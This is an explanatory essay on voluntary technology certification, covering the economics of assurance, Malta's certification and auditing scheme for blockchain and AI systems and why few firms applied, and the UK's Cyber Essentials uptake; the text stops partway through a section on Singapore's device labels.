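# What voluntary technology certification schemes show about future markets for AI assurance

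## What a technology certificate promises, and how it can fail

In certification, an outside body examines a product, system or organisation and states in writing that it meets a published standard. The law requires certification for some goods, but much technology certification is voluntary, meaning that companies apply and pay for it even though no general law requires them to. Examples include management certificates such as ISO 9001 (which covers how a company controls quality), national cybersecurity marks, the seals that websites show to customers, and Malta's state certification scheme for blockchain and AI systems.

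Certification is one kind of assurance, which means checking a claim about a system or an organisation and reporting the result to people who rely on it. AI assurance is newer than many other kinds, and some of its designers have borrowed from older certification schemes. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a review of early programmes, describes a "Turing Certification" that Australia's Chief Scientist proposed in 2018 with the FairTrade label as one of its models. The record of the older schemes offers evidence on whether certifiers in a voluntary market would examine AI systems seriously or supply rubber stamps, meaning certificates whose award depends little on the true state of what they cover.

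### Why a seller would pay for an examination

Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. The radiologists see the order in which the images reach them, but not how often the software puts an urgent case at the bottom of the list. A year of use may not show them either, because a missed case can come to light late, in another hospital, or never. The company that built the software knows more, including at least what it tested and what it skipped.

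Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how such a gap in knowledge can stop all trade in a market. In the model, the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all cars sell at one price. If the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they will not pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers value that at about 0.56. At any price *p*, the cars on offer have an average quality of at most *p*/2 and are worth at most 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so nobody trades.

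This happens because the owners in the model know the quality of their cars but can't prove it to buyers. If the owners knew as little about each car as the buyers do, the cars would sell.

A seller with a good product therefore has a reason to pay someone buyers will believe. Akerlof observed that a merchant who could identify and guarantee good cars could earn up to the full difference between the sellers' price and the buyers' price, and a certifier's fee can come out of the same margin. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas among the institutions that counter the problem. Akerlof also wrote, about schools, that the certifying establishment must itself be credible, and this condition applies to any certifier.

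The owner of a bad car eventually finds out that it is bad. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after buying them. Car repair is the usual example. As *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains, the driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one at all. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that economists have since used the term in two senses. In the first, the customer notices the benefit but does not know what treatment the problem called for. In the second, the customer knows what he wants but cannot easily find out whether he got it, as with organic food. The hospital's problem is mostly of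 the second kind. A brand name gives it little protection, because buyers can punish a seller only after noticing that the product is bad.

Cihon and colleagues also separate qualities that outsiders could detect from those they could not, a distinction that matters for AI. Some qualities, such as bias, appear only as a pattern across many cases, so a single buyer could not collect the data but an organised outsider could. Others, such as whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before release, leave no trace in the product that an outsider could find. Cihon and colleagues call these Potemkin attributes, and checking them requires access to the company's records and staff.

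A certificate for qualities like these is itself hard to judge, because a hospital that cannot tell whether the software is sound also cannot tell whether the auditor checked it properly. Competition among certifiers might not fix this. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 936 participants acted as buyers and sellers of a credence good. They varied whether sellers had to supply a sufficient quality (liability), whether sellers had to charge for what they had really supplied (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose among several sellers. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied too little. Reputation had little effect, while liability had a large one. The experiment applies to certification only by analogy,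 since it had no certifiers and its liability rule made insufficient service impossible, which is much stronger than the risk of a lawsuit. Still, it gives a reason not to take a busy market with many certificates as a sign of careful checking.

### Who checks, who pays and who learns what

In the hospital's case, certification would work as follows. A standards organisation publishes the requirements. The best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies. The software company, as applicant, chooses a certification body. An auditor, either from that body's staff or from a separate firm, examines the company or its software against the standard. The certification body considers the findings and decides whether to issue the certificate on which the hospital will rely. An accreditation body, usually a national one,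 examines the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial.

The applicant pays for the check, and the hospital contributes only through the price of the software. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), the accreditation body IAS's summary of the principles for bodies that certify management systems, describes a paying client as a threat to impartiality.

Like the money, information passes from the applicant outwards, and each party receives less of it than the one before. The auditor sees only a sample of the company's work, so, as IAS notes, no audit guarantees complete conformity. The certification body sees what the auditor found. The hospital can usually learn that a certificate exists, what it covers and whether it is still valid, but not normally how close the company came to failing, because the principles make a client's certification status open and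 its proprietary information confidential.

Accreditation gives the hospital some reason to trust the certification body, but no more information about the software. ISO advises companies to check for accreditation when they choose a certifier, but adds that it is not compulsory and that a body without it may still be reputable. The certificate also doesn't guarantee the hospital any legal remedy. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025, such a statement "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", so the hospital needs some other basis for a claim if the software fails.

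ISO reserves the word certification for statements by a third party, which must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in using the product. A supplier who vouches for its own product makes a declaration. A check by the buyer, or by someone the buyer sends, is a second-party activity. These categories depend on who controls the work, so if a software company hires an outside consultant to audit it but directs the work, ISO still classes the audit as first-party. Declarations are cheap and quick. Cihon and colleagues rated self-certification of AI systems as highly feasible and poor at matching claims to facts, though they thought strong penalties after the event could improve it.

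Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate would cover the X-ray software itself, perhaps only one version and one use. An organisation's certificate would cover the company, and under a management system standard such as ISO 9001 the auditor checks how the company runs its processes, not how well its software performs. A certificate for a person might show only that an engineer passed a course. Finland's public course *Elements of AI*, for example, awards a certificate to anyone who completes 90 per cent of the exercises and scores at least half marks on those attempted. Any of these certificates lets someone print "certified" in a brochure, so a careful buyer reads the scope, ISO's term for the range of things the statement covers.

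### Two kinds of decoupling

Cihon and colleagues borrow two terms from management research for ways that certification fails. The first, symbol-substance decoupling, means holding a certificate without carrying out the practices it certifies. Suppose the standard requires the software company to have a doctor review a weekly sample of the images that the software ranked least urgent. The company writes the procedure, appoints a doctor and shows the auditor a folder of signed forms. But the doctor signs the forms in a batch at the end of the month and has never opened any of the images.

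Means-ends decoupling means carrying out the required practices without achieving the result they were meant to produce. Suppose the doctor reviews the images faithfully, but all of them come from the hospital where the company developed the software. The software is weak on images from portable scanners, which that hospital does not use. The company meets the requirement in full, yet the software still puts urgent cases at other hospitals at the bottom of the list.

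A more diligent auditor would have caught the doctor with the batch of forms. For failures like this, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment, independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. These measures would not have helped with the portable scanners, because the standard itself was at fault. It is also uncertain how well outside checking ensures that AI certificates match the systems they cover. Cihon and colleagues rate it "high" in a summary table but "medium" in the text, and they present the ratings as their own judgements.

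The distinction comes from Bromley and Powell (2012). In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, they argue that the gap between means and ends has become the more common and consequential of the two. Organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies say, whether or not the policies work, and monitoring can draw resources away from the goal.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that fixing one failure can worsen the other. To stop companies from faking compliance, scheme designers write concrete, uniform rules. Where causes are complex and circumstances vary, such rules fit many cases badly and leave companies little room to do something better. For example, a rule that a doctor must review fifty images a week is easy to audit, but a rule that the company must search for whatever weaknesses its software has is closer to the scheme's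 purpose and much easier to fake. Wijen's argument is conceptual and uses social and environmental standards as examples, but it applies where outsiders cannot easily observe practices or measure results, as is the case in AI development. Wijen thinks better design can reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

### Telling scrutiny from a rubber stamp

An observer who can see neither the software nor the audit has to judge a certification scheme by its record. Five things are worth checking: whether enough companies join, whether the scheme rejects weak applicants, whether certified systems are better than uncertified ones, whether certification itself causes the improvement, and whether the scheme withdraws certificates that prove wrong.

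Low enrolment is easy to interpret, since buyers cannot choose among certified products that do not exist. Malta's AI programme opened in the summer of 2020, and Cihon and colleagues reported in May 2021 that nobody had yet applied. High enrolment is harder to interpret, because certification can be more or less voluntary. Some companies apply because they want to, and could give up the certificate without losing a customer. Others apply because customers have come to expect it. Still others have no real choice if they want a large buyer's business, because the buyer's contracts require the certificate even though no law does. ISO notes that certification is a contractual or legal requirement in some industries. High enrolment on such terms is evidence that an important customer asked for certificates, but not that anybody learned much from the checking.

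A certification check that nobody fails may still be a real test if weak companies stay away or fix their faults before the decision. The number of formal refusals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many applicants gave up and which faults auditors made the others correct. Stricter checks are not always better, because a certifier can wrongly reject a sound system. Cihon and colleagues also warn that burdensome assessments may deter companies that would have passed.

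If certified systems fail less often than uncertified ones, the hospital can use the certificate to pick a supplier, whatever the reason for the difference. The reason may be a selection effect, in which careful companies are more inclined to apply and the audit itself changes nothing. In that case, a government that required every company to be certified would not see the same difference, because the careless companies would hold certificates too.

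Wijen also cites research suggesting that sustainability standards may attract poor performers. Of the studies of such standards that Wijen lists, some found a positive effect, some a modest one, and others no correlation or a negative one. To separate the effect of certification from differences in which companies apply, researchers have to follow the same companies before and after certification, or compare them with similar companies that did not apply.

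A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and surveillance, meaning repeated checks while the certificate runs, should show when either is needed. The number of withdrawals is a poor measure of how strictly a scheme enforces its rules. ISO gives a client's own request as one example of a reason for withdrawal, so a company that lost interest can be counted alongside one that broke the rules. Cases in which a certified system turned out to be unsound are more informative. One such failure does not prove that the auditor was careless, since audits rely on samples. The case against the scheme is much stronger if the certification body then leaves the certificate in place, or withdraws it without telling the buyers who relied on it.

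## Malta's certification of blockchain and AI systems

In July 2018 Malta's parliament passed three laws on blockchain and related businesses. The *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act* (2018) created a public regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). The *Innovative Technology Services and Arrangements Act* (2018) allowed the MDIA to certify software and register the private firms that examine it. The third law, the Virtual Financial Assets Act, covered cryptocurrency businesses, which need a licence from a different body, the Malta Financial Services Authority.

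A blockchain is a record that many computers share and whose entries are hard to alter. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out transactions automatically. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) think it important to establish that these programs work correctly, because their mistakes are hard to undo and the programs may be hard to stop. The law's term for software that the state could certify was "innovative technology arrangement". It covered blockchains and smart contracts at first, and the minister could add other technologies on the authority's advice (Chambers, *The Malta Digital Innovation Authority bringing sanity to the Blockchain Island frenzy*).

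Malta's laws were meant both to protect users and to attract business. The Malta Employers' Association expected them to give people more certainty about new technology and to put Malta at the front of a promising industry. The 2018 Act made MDIA responsible for promoting innovation as well as regulating it. In its *Annual Report 2022*, the authority still undertook both to advance Malta as a technology hub and to safeguard users. A certifier with both aims has reason to keep its certificates strict, but also to issue many of them.

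MDIA's guidelines for AI systems came later, in October 2019. A legal notice in 2020 extended certification to non-blockchain software whose failure could cause serious harm. MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* quotes the notice, whose examples of such harm include loss of life, damage to people's rights and large financial losses.

### From blueprint to certificate

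The X-ray software in the earlier example would have qualified easily if its maker had applied in 2021. According to Ellul and colleagues, an AI system's logic had to be based on underlying datasets, and the system needed at least one of four other qualities, such as the ability to predict results for new inputs. They wanted the definition to cover everything from deep learning to optimisation algorithms.

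The company would start by writing a blueprint, a document that describes what the system does, why the company built it, how its engineers designed and tested it, and what its limits are. For an AI system, the blueprint also names the techniques used and explains how the company manages their risks, such as discriminatory bias in the training data. Some of the blueprint has to be written for users in non-technical English, including the accuracy they should expect.

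MDIA then reviews the blueprint and the other documents, carries out due diligence and issues a letter of intent. After that, the company can appoint a systems auditor, a firm registered with MDIA. According to MDIA's *Recognitions* page, the company may engage any registered auditor on commercial terms. MDIA checks that the chosen firm has the right skills for the system.

Registered auditors took on several duties. MDIA's *Systems Auditor Certificate* (2019), issued to KPMG, required the firm to carry at least €1 million of professional indemnity insurance, nominate at least two subject matter experts and keep its working papers for at least five years. The firm and its experts had to be independent of the company they audited, and each expert had to sign for their own part of the report. MDIA could also review the quality of an auditor's work and suspend a firm or remove it from the register.

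The auditor works under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. The standard sets general principles for quality management and ethical behaviour but contains nothing specific to software, so the authority had to supply the technical content. The AI guidelines propose 63 controls, or points for the auditor to test, under principles such as fairness, human autonomy and prevention of harm. An applicant can treat some controls as irrelevant to its system but must explain why in the blueprint.

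To assess the software itself, the auditor mostly reviews the code, comparing it with the blueprint. The auditor also looks at how the company develops and operates the system. The auditor is a separate firm from the certification body, MDIA, which then reviews the audit report and decides whether to issue a certificate. A company needs another audit whenever it makes a material change to the system and when it renews the certificate every two years.

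The first audit is normally a Type 1 audit, which checks whether the system functions correctly. A later Type 2 audit uses live data to check whether the controls worked over a period of time. BDO Malta, another registered auditor, says the authority can call for a Type 2 audit whenever it wants one. In the X-ray case, a Type 1 auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for a doctor's weekly review of low-priority images. A Type 2 auditor would be much more likely to notice if the doctor was signing the forms without opening the images.

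Means-ends decoupling is harder for this audit to catch, because the auditor measures the system against the company's own description. In MaltaToday's *DELTA Summit*, McCarthy, the authority's first chief executive, described the authority's role as making sure that the software does "what it promises to do". A company could meet that standard with a mediocre product by promising little. The 63 controls partly guard against this, but Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that the control objectives define which behaviours an auditor must check and leave open how to check them.

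A code review also reveals less about an AI system than about an ordinary program. Code determines how an ordinary program behaves, but much of a trained model's behaviour depends on what it learnt from its data. Ellul and colleagues write that for many techniques, an expert can understand the code and the algorithm and still be unable to tell what the system has learnt. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the engineers implemented the algorithm properly, but not that the software will rank a patient's scan correctly.

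### Controls on a running system

The Maltese scheme dealt with this weakness by adding controls that operate while the system is in use. One is the harness, a software layer that monitors the system's inputs and outputs. The blueprint sets boundaries for both and describes what the harness should do when an input or output falls outside them. If a harness would not suit the system, the applicant has to justify leaving it out and propose another way to monitor and contain the system's behaviour.

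The forensic node is a secure store that records inputs and outputs in real time, along with any data that might help explain how the system reached a result. Auditors can use it to check whether the controls worked, and authorities can use it in an investigation. MaltaCEOs reports that an applicant who could not build one had to find another tamper-proof way to store the information in Malta in real time.

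The applicant must also appoint a technical administrator, a service provider who can step in if MDIA, another authority or a court requires it. For example, if an AI system began to discriminate after further training, the administrator would halt it and restore an older model. The applicant therefore has to keep regular snapshots of its models.

In the earlier example, where the X-ray software performed badly on portable scanners, the harness would have caught the problem only if somebody had thought to set a boundary for unfamiliar scanners. The forensic node would have kept the evidence, so an investigator could later work out which images the software had misjudged. The administrator could have shut the software down once someone noticed the problem. The controls are better suited to limiting and explaining a failure than to predicting it, but they still offer more than most certificates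 do.

The hospital might also have had a stronger legal position than it would expect from ISO's vocabulary. Ellul and colleagues report that if a certified system behaves differently from its English description, the description prevails under the 2018 Act. This gives the buyer some written promise to cite, although a vague description would help little.

Certification costs the applicant money at several stages. MDIA's *Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2022), a consultation document, proposed a processing fee payable in stages, the first on application, and raised the possibility of rebates for start-ups. The applicant also has to pay the auditor. Under the terms of KPMG's registration, the auditor collected a further fee for registering the audit report and passed it on to MDIA within thirty days. The harness, the forensic node and the administrator are additional costs.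 For a company that retrains its models often, repeated audits could be the largest cost, depending on what MDIA counts as a material change.

### The founders' case for voluntary certification

The fullest argument for the scheme is a paper whose authors include people who ran it. Ellul chaired the authority, McCarthy had been its chief executive, and a third author was its chief regulatory officer. Two more, Juanita Brockdorff and Matthew Scerri, worked for KPMG, which had named both as members of its systems audit team when it announced its registration (KPMG, 2019). The paper is dated 15 April 2021 and KPMG's certificate ran until 23 May 2021, so staff of a firm that sold these audits helped to write the case for them. The first page lists the authors' employers, and these ties don't make their reasoning wrong. However, the paper offers little evidence that the scheme worked, since it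 includes no count of applicants or certificates.

Ellul and colleagues note that software failures can be expensive. In 2012 a bug in a trading algorithm cost Knight Capital 460 million US dollars in less than an hour. AI systems can go wrong even when the code has no bugs, because of poor training or unbalanced data. Ellul and colleagues conclude that some AI systems need outside checking, but they oppose a law requiring it for all of them.

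One of their reasons is that nobody can draw a firm line between AI and other software. A law that tried to would leave out similar products or cover a lot of harmless software. They also argue that the harm usually comes from the activity, not the technology. An insurer can discriminate with a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk. When the US Congress banned discrimination in lending by sex and marital status in 1974, it regulated credit decisions, and the law still applies whatever method a lender uses. By contrast, a program that learns someone's sleeping habits to save energy at home needs little or no regulation.

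They therefore want each sector's own regulator to decide when a system needs an audit. A financial regulator could require one for automated trading, and a transport regulator for driverless cars. Few such regulators have the staff to examine software, so a single national technology authority would set up the checks for all of them. Anyone not required to have an audit could apply for one voluntarily if they saw an advantage in it. In the MaltaCEOs article, MDIA also recommended that the lead authority in each sector decide whether to make certification compulsory.

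Ellul and colleagues give two examples of regulators that did require MDIA audits. The Malta Financial Services Authority required them for cryptocurrency businesses, and the national health authority required one for Malta's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Ellul and colleagues do not report what the auditor found in the app.

The argument about definitions is not decisive, since MDIA also had to define AI to decide who could apply, and did so with a short list of criteria. A bad definition does less damage in a voluntary scheme, because a company it wrongly excludes loses only the chance of a certificate. But lawmakers could also reduce the damage by limiting compulsory rules to dangerous uses.

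A more serious difficulty is that some activities have no regulator, or too many. Ellul and colleagues mention the recommendation systems of large social media platforms and say they have no answer to who should oversee them. They also ask, without answering, whether anyone should regulate software that many applications are built on. That question has become more pressing since they wrote, because one AI model may now serve a bank, a hospital and a school. Under the Maltese plan, each of the three would have to wait for its own regulator to ask for an audit, and none of these regulators would be responsible for the model as a whole.

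### Certificates and auditors

Neither MDIA's annual report for 2022 nor its *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025* gives a total for the full certificates the authority has issued since 2018. The 2025 report does describe MDIA's own ISO 9001 certificate, which it kept after a surveillance audit, and an award for its human resources practices. The authority publishes a list of its registered auditors, but we found no similar public list of certified systems. Some systems may have been certified, but without a total, a buyer cannot easily tell how many have passed, let alone how many have failed.

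MDIA's accounts make it unlikely that the authority had a busy, fee-earning certification business in 2021 or 2022. It earned €108,500 from what it calls its own operations in 2021, about 5 per cent of its revenue, and €20,000 in 2022, less than 1 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from the Maltese state, which paid it a subvention of more than €2 million each year. The accounts do not break down the own-operations income, or roughly another €100,000 a year of "other income", so the number of certificates cannot be worked out from them. They also suggest that the authority had little financial reason to please applicants, unlike the auditors, whom the applicants hired.

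The one direct observation of demand for AI certification comes from Cihon and colleagues, who reported that nobody had applied by May 2021. In its 2022 annual report, MDIA described a planned new framework as a way to widen its certification beyond blockchain systems. Its AI programme had been open since 2020, so this description suggests that little had come of the programme.

The auditors are better documented. MaltaToday named KPMG, PwC, BDO and STIS among the first that MDIA accredited, and KPMG and BDO both announced their registration in May 2019. MDIA later welcomed Fact Technologies as the fifth. In 2021 BDO Malta announced that it was the only business in the country from the first group to have its registration reconfirmed. BDO made this claim in its own publicity, without saying whether the other firms failed to meet the requirements or chose not to renew.

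By June 2026, MDIA's *System Auditors* page listed only one firm, RNG Labs International, and no longer included BDO. FinanceMalta's *RNG Labs International Ltd* describes a company that works mainly for the gaming, financial services and blockchain industries and tests, among other things, the random number generators in online games. The firm may well be able to bring in AI experts, as the rules allow. Applicants may choose any registered auditor, but with only one listed, they have no alternative if that firm has a conflict of interest.

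A shortage of work most likely explains the decline. An auditor has to pay for insurance, keep its experts' training up to date (at least twenty hours a year) and renew its registration, even if it has no clients. As auditors leave, the shortage can get worse, because companies are less likely to apply to a scheme with few auditors.

### The replacement scheme and the EU AI Act

MDIA was preparing a replacement by 2022. In that year's annual report, it aimed to work "with" innovative businesses instead of "against" them, and to put more emphasis on policy and guidance. Its chief technology officer said in BusinessNow.mt's *Providing a holistic support package to stakeholders in Malta's technology sphere* that the authority had originally focused on blockchain but had come to think other technologies, including traditional ones, could benefit from the same kind of trust. MDIA issued guidelines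 for the new scheme, *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023), in December 2023. In its 2025 report, the authority states that the framework has replaced the voluntary certification it introduced in 2018.

The framework has four levels. At Level 0, a company assesses itself and receives an acknowledgement, which shows only that it took part. Level 1 is the technology sandbox, where developers receive guidance while bringing a system into line with recognised standards. Level 2 is a technology review. Companies at Level 1 or 2 can earn a "Mark of Credit", but only Level 3, technology assurance, leads to a certificate. Applicants can also choose what they want to be assessed against, according to MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* page.

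This makes it easier to get started, and a small company might reasonably begin with a questionnaire and work its way up. It also makes the results harder to interpret. Two companies can both display some form of official recognition when one has filled in a form and the other has been through an outside audit, and companies at the same level may have chosen to have different things examined. A buyer who does not check the level and scope could easily give a self-assessment more credit than it deserves.

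The sandbox is the best evidence of demand under the new framework. A company can stay in it for up to four years, and an independent auditor or technical expert assesses its system at the end of each phase. MDIA counted ten active applications in 2025. Two were from companies already working through their plans, three were from companies that finished during the year, and five were from new candidates. Two of the new candidates joined, two were still under review in December, and one withdrew.

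In July 2026, MDIA's *Technology Sandbox* page listed a single Mark of Credit, awarded to the Ministry for the Environment, Energy and Public Cleanliness. The recipient was part of the same government that runs the scheme, and buyers would have found no private company listed. Three companies completed all their milestones in 2025, but none of them appears there. The list may be out of date, or perhaps companies can finish the programme without receiving a mark.

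MDIA also runs a scheme that recognises individuals as technical experts in fields such as AI or cybersecurity. In 2025 it received nine applications. It approved two new ones, renewed six and rejected one. The rejection is a small sign that MDIA turns people away, but it concerned a person's qualifications and doesn't show how strictly MDIA would judge a product.

MDIA grew from 21 employees in 2022 to 44 in 2025, even as certification became less important. Much of its new work comes from European law. In 2025 Malta passed legislation to implement the EU AI Act and made MDIA the lead authority. MDIA now oversees the market for all AI systems except those for law enforcement, which the data protection commissioner oversees. It is also the notifying authority for conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check products against the Act. The legislation also provides for penalties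 and enforcement powers.

Ellul and colleagues had advised countries to set up national technology regulators instead of imposing mandatory regulation on AI, but Malta now has both. However, they considered their approach close to the European Commission's early plans from 2020, which proposed compulsory rules for high-risk uses and a voluntary label for the rest. The main difference is that they would have let each sector's regulator decide which uses are risky.

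### Why demand was weak

When Cihon and colleagues studied Malta's AI programme in 2021, it was less than a year old, and a slow start might have meant only that companies had not heard of it. Five years later, there is still no evidence of a rush to get certified. Malta's rules included two of the safeguards they recommended from the beginning, regular re-audits and independent auditors. Whether these rules produced accurate certificates is unknown, because no group of certified AI systems has been published that could be used to check. There is more support for their warning about burdensome assessments, which fits the authority's later decision to replace one full examination with a graded series of lighter ones.

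There is therefore some evidence that cost deterred applicants. Ellul and colleagues accept that audits are burdensome for businesses, and in the 2022 report MDIA's chief executive wanted to "reduce barriers to entry" for newcomers. But cost cannot be the only explanation, because the lighter programme had only ten active applications in 2025, including some from companies that were leaving. Cryptocurrency businesses had to obtain systems audits when applying for a licence, and those that went ahead accepted the expense because the licence was worth having. Voluntary applicants faced similar bills but could expect much less in return.

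Malta is also a small market. The authority's digital innovation hub, which helps companies adopt new technology, had just over 220 members in 2025, and not all of them would have had a product to certify. According to the government's services page, *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)*, the new framework is open only to applicants with "a reasonable element of substance in connection to Malta". A foreign developer with no presence on the island could not apply, and a Maltese company selling abroad would have to persuade its customers to trust a certificate from a little-known authority. These limits may explain why the scheme never became large, but they do less to explain why AI developers already in Malta did not apply in the first year.

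Another possible explanation is that cryptocurrency firms, the scheme's most likely customers, left Malta. If many did leave, auditors would have lost clients that were required to be audited, which would fit the shrinking register. However, MDIA's reports for 2022 and 2025 do not track such departures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It would mainly affect blockchain certification, since a developer of medical software had no reason to leave with the crypto firms.

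European law is a more likely explanation in the case of AI. From 2020, developers could see that compulsory EU rules were probably coming and that a Maltese certificate might not satisfy them, so it made sense to wait unless they needed a certificate immediately. The government seems to have recognised this. Malta Business Weekly reported that the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, presented the sandbox as a way for AI developers to prepare for the certification that EU regulation would bring. European law doesn't explain the first two years of the blockchain scheme, when no comparable European certificate was expected.

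The explanation that fits the most evidence is that few buyers or regulators asked for certification. When the financial regulator made audits a condition of a licence, large accounting firms registered to provide them. When the health authority wanted the contact-tracing app examined, it was audited. There is little evidence of demand outside such cases. This supports the founders' argument that sector regulators can require companies to use a voluntary scheme, but gives much less support to their hope that ordinary companies would see a benefit in volunteering.

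The compulsory cases show demand for audits, but not necessarily for certificates. The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019) lists applicants for a financial licence separately from companies seeking voluntary certification, and both groups needed a systems audit. A cryptocurrency firm could presumably give its audit report to the financial regulator without ever asking MDIA for a certificate. Auditors may therefore have done many more audits than a list of certificates would show. MDIA could settle this, because KPMG's registration terms required the auditor to send it a fee for every audit report.

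## Why companies apply: purchasing rules, legal duties and reputation

Suppose a certificate costs a software company 40,000 euros a year, including the audit, fees and staff time, and the company makes 10 cents of profit on each euro of sales. The certificate pays for itself only if it brings in 400,000 euros of extra sales a year. If the only benefit is a better reputation, the managers can't easily predict whether they will reach that figure, because some customers will never notice the certificate and others would have bought the software anyway.

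Suppose a hospital group invites bids for a contract worth 1 million euros and accepts only certified suppliers. The winner makes 100,000 euros of profit before certification costs, and each bidder pays 40,000 euros for a certificate, whether it wins or not. A company with a chance *p* of winning can expect to gain 100,000*p* − 40,000 euros, so it should apply for certification if its chance is better than 40 per cent. The decision is easy for a company that already has the contract and expects to keep it, and for one that sees several such tenders a year, since one certificate covers them all.

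A law can make the decision even easier. If a country bans the sale of uncertified routers, a manufacturer has to weigh the cost of certification against all its profit in that country.

This reasoning suggests that companies will apply mostly when a buyer or a law requires the certificate. Five schemes, from Britain, Singapore, the United States, the European Union and Dubai, offer a rough test because they differ in who asks for the certificate and why.

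### Cyber Essentials and the government contract rule

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, covers five basic protections against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates. At the basic level, a company answers a questionnaire about its systems, a board member signs it and a certification body checks the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems for weaknesses. Both certificates last a year.

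The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), a note for public buyers, sets out when suppliers need a certificate. The rule dates from 2014 and applies to central government departments, their agencies and NHS bodies. It covers contracts in which the supplier handles citizens' or officials' personal information, or runs systems that hold certain government data. A firm that helps unemployed people write their CVs would normally fall under the rule, but a self-employed driving instructor with ten pupils would not.

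Buyers must not apply the rule to every contract, and a supplier without a certificate can instead show that it has equivalent controls. The certificate covers all or part of the supplier's organisation, as the supplier chooses, and gives no assurance about its products. According to the note, the basic level costs smaller companies £300 to £500 plus VAT. At a 10 per cent margin, a company would need only £3,000 to £5,000 of extra sales to recover that fee, although it may also have to replace old equipment or change how its staff work.

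DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), from the British government's cyber security team, reports 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to 30 June 2026, 46,245 basic and 15,185 Plus. Every Plus holder also needs a basic certificate, so the total counts some organisations twice. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of the official data, therefore counts only the basic certificates, which are equivalent to about 3.3 per cent of British businesses with employees, up from 2.7 per cent a year earlier. The share is about 52 per cent for large employers, 24 per cent for medium-sized ones, 7 per cent for small ones and 1.4 per cent for those with fewer than ten staff. These shares are probably a little high, because charities and public bodies also hold certificates but are not counted as businesses, and one organisation can hold several.

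### What applicants say about their reasons

Two sources cover why organisations apply, and their results differ. The research firm Pye Tait asked current and former certificate holders for their single main reason for first getting certified, as part of the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Every applicant for a basic certificate also gives a reason on the application form.

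| Main reason | DSIT survey, late 2023 | Application forms, year to June 2026, from CyberSmart |
|---|---|---|
| A contract required it | 35% | 24% |
| A customer required it | 17% | 0% |
| To reassure customers | 19% | 40% |
| To improve security | 16% | 30% |
| A regulator, insurer or grant provider required it | not listed separately | 5% |

Just over half of the survey respondents said they applied because somebody required it, compared with fewer than a third of applicants on the forms. Part of the difference comes from timing. The survey asked about the first certificate, whereas about 73 per cent of the applications were renewals, and a company that first applied to win a contract may give a different reason five years later. Certification bodies also passed the survey link on to their own clients, so the sample was not random.

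The zero in the table is misleading. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, according to the government, no organisation sought a certificate in the past year because a customer asked for it. CyberSmart points out that this answer dropped to zero from 2024, which suggests the form changed. In the same year, more than 5,700 applicants said they needed the certificate for a commercial contract, and most of them would presumably have said that a customer had asked for it.

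It is also unclear how much of the demand comes from government. DSIT attributes the 35 per cent in its survey to government contracts, but the answer respondents chose mentioned only a contract requirement. The forms separate government contracts from commercial ones, and slightly more applicants cite commercial contracts.

The trend in the reasons applicants give on their forms suggests that companies don't apply only when they have to. The number of basic certificates rose by about 13,200 between the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2026. In CyberSmart's tables, applicants who wanted to give their customers confidence account for about 61 per cent of that increase, and those with a government contract for about 7 per cent. The government rule did not change in substance over this period, so it cannot explain much of the growth by itself.

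These applicants may still have felt some pressure. CyberSmart notes that a firm trying to reassure its customers may be responding to the same expectations as a firm whose contract requires certification. A supplier that loses a bid to a certified rival may decide to get certified before anyone asks it to.

### Device labels in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in 2020, certifies products such as smart home devices and grades them by level. *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), reports that 870 products had earned a label by mid-February 2026. Level 1 requirements include unique default passwords, software updates and a process for handling newly found weaknesses. The ministry considers this too little against attackers who exploit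 poor encryption, authentication or data storage, so it wants routers to meet Level 2.

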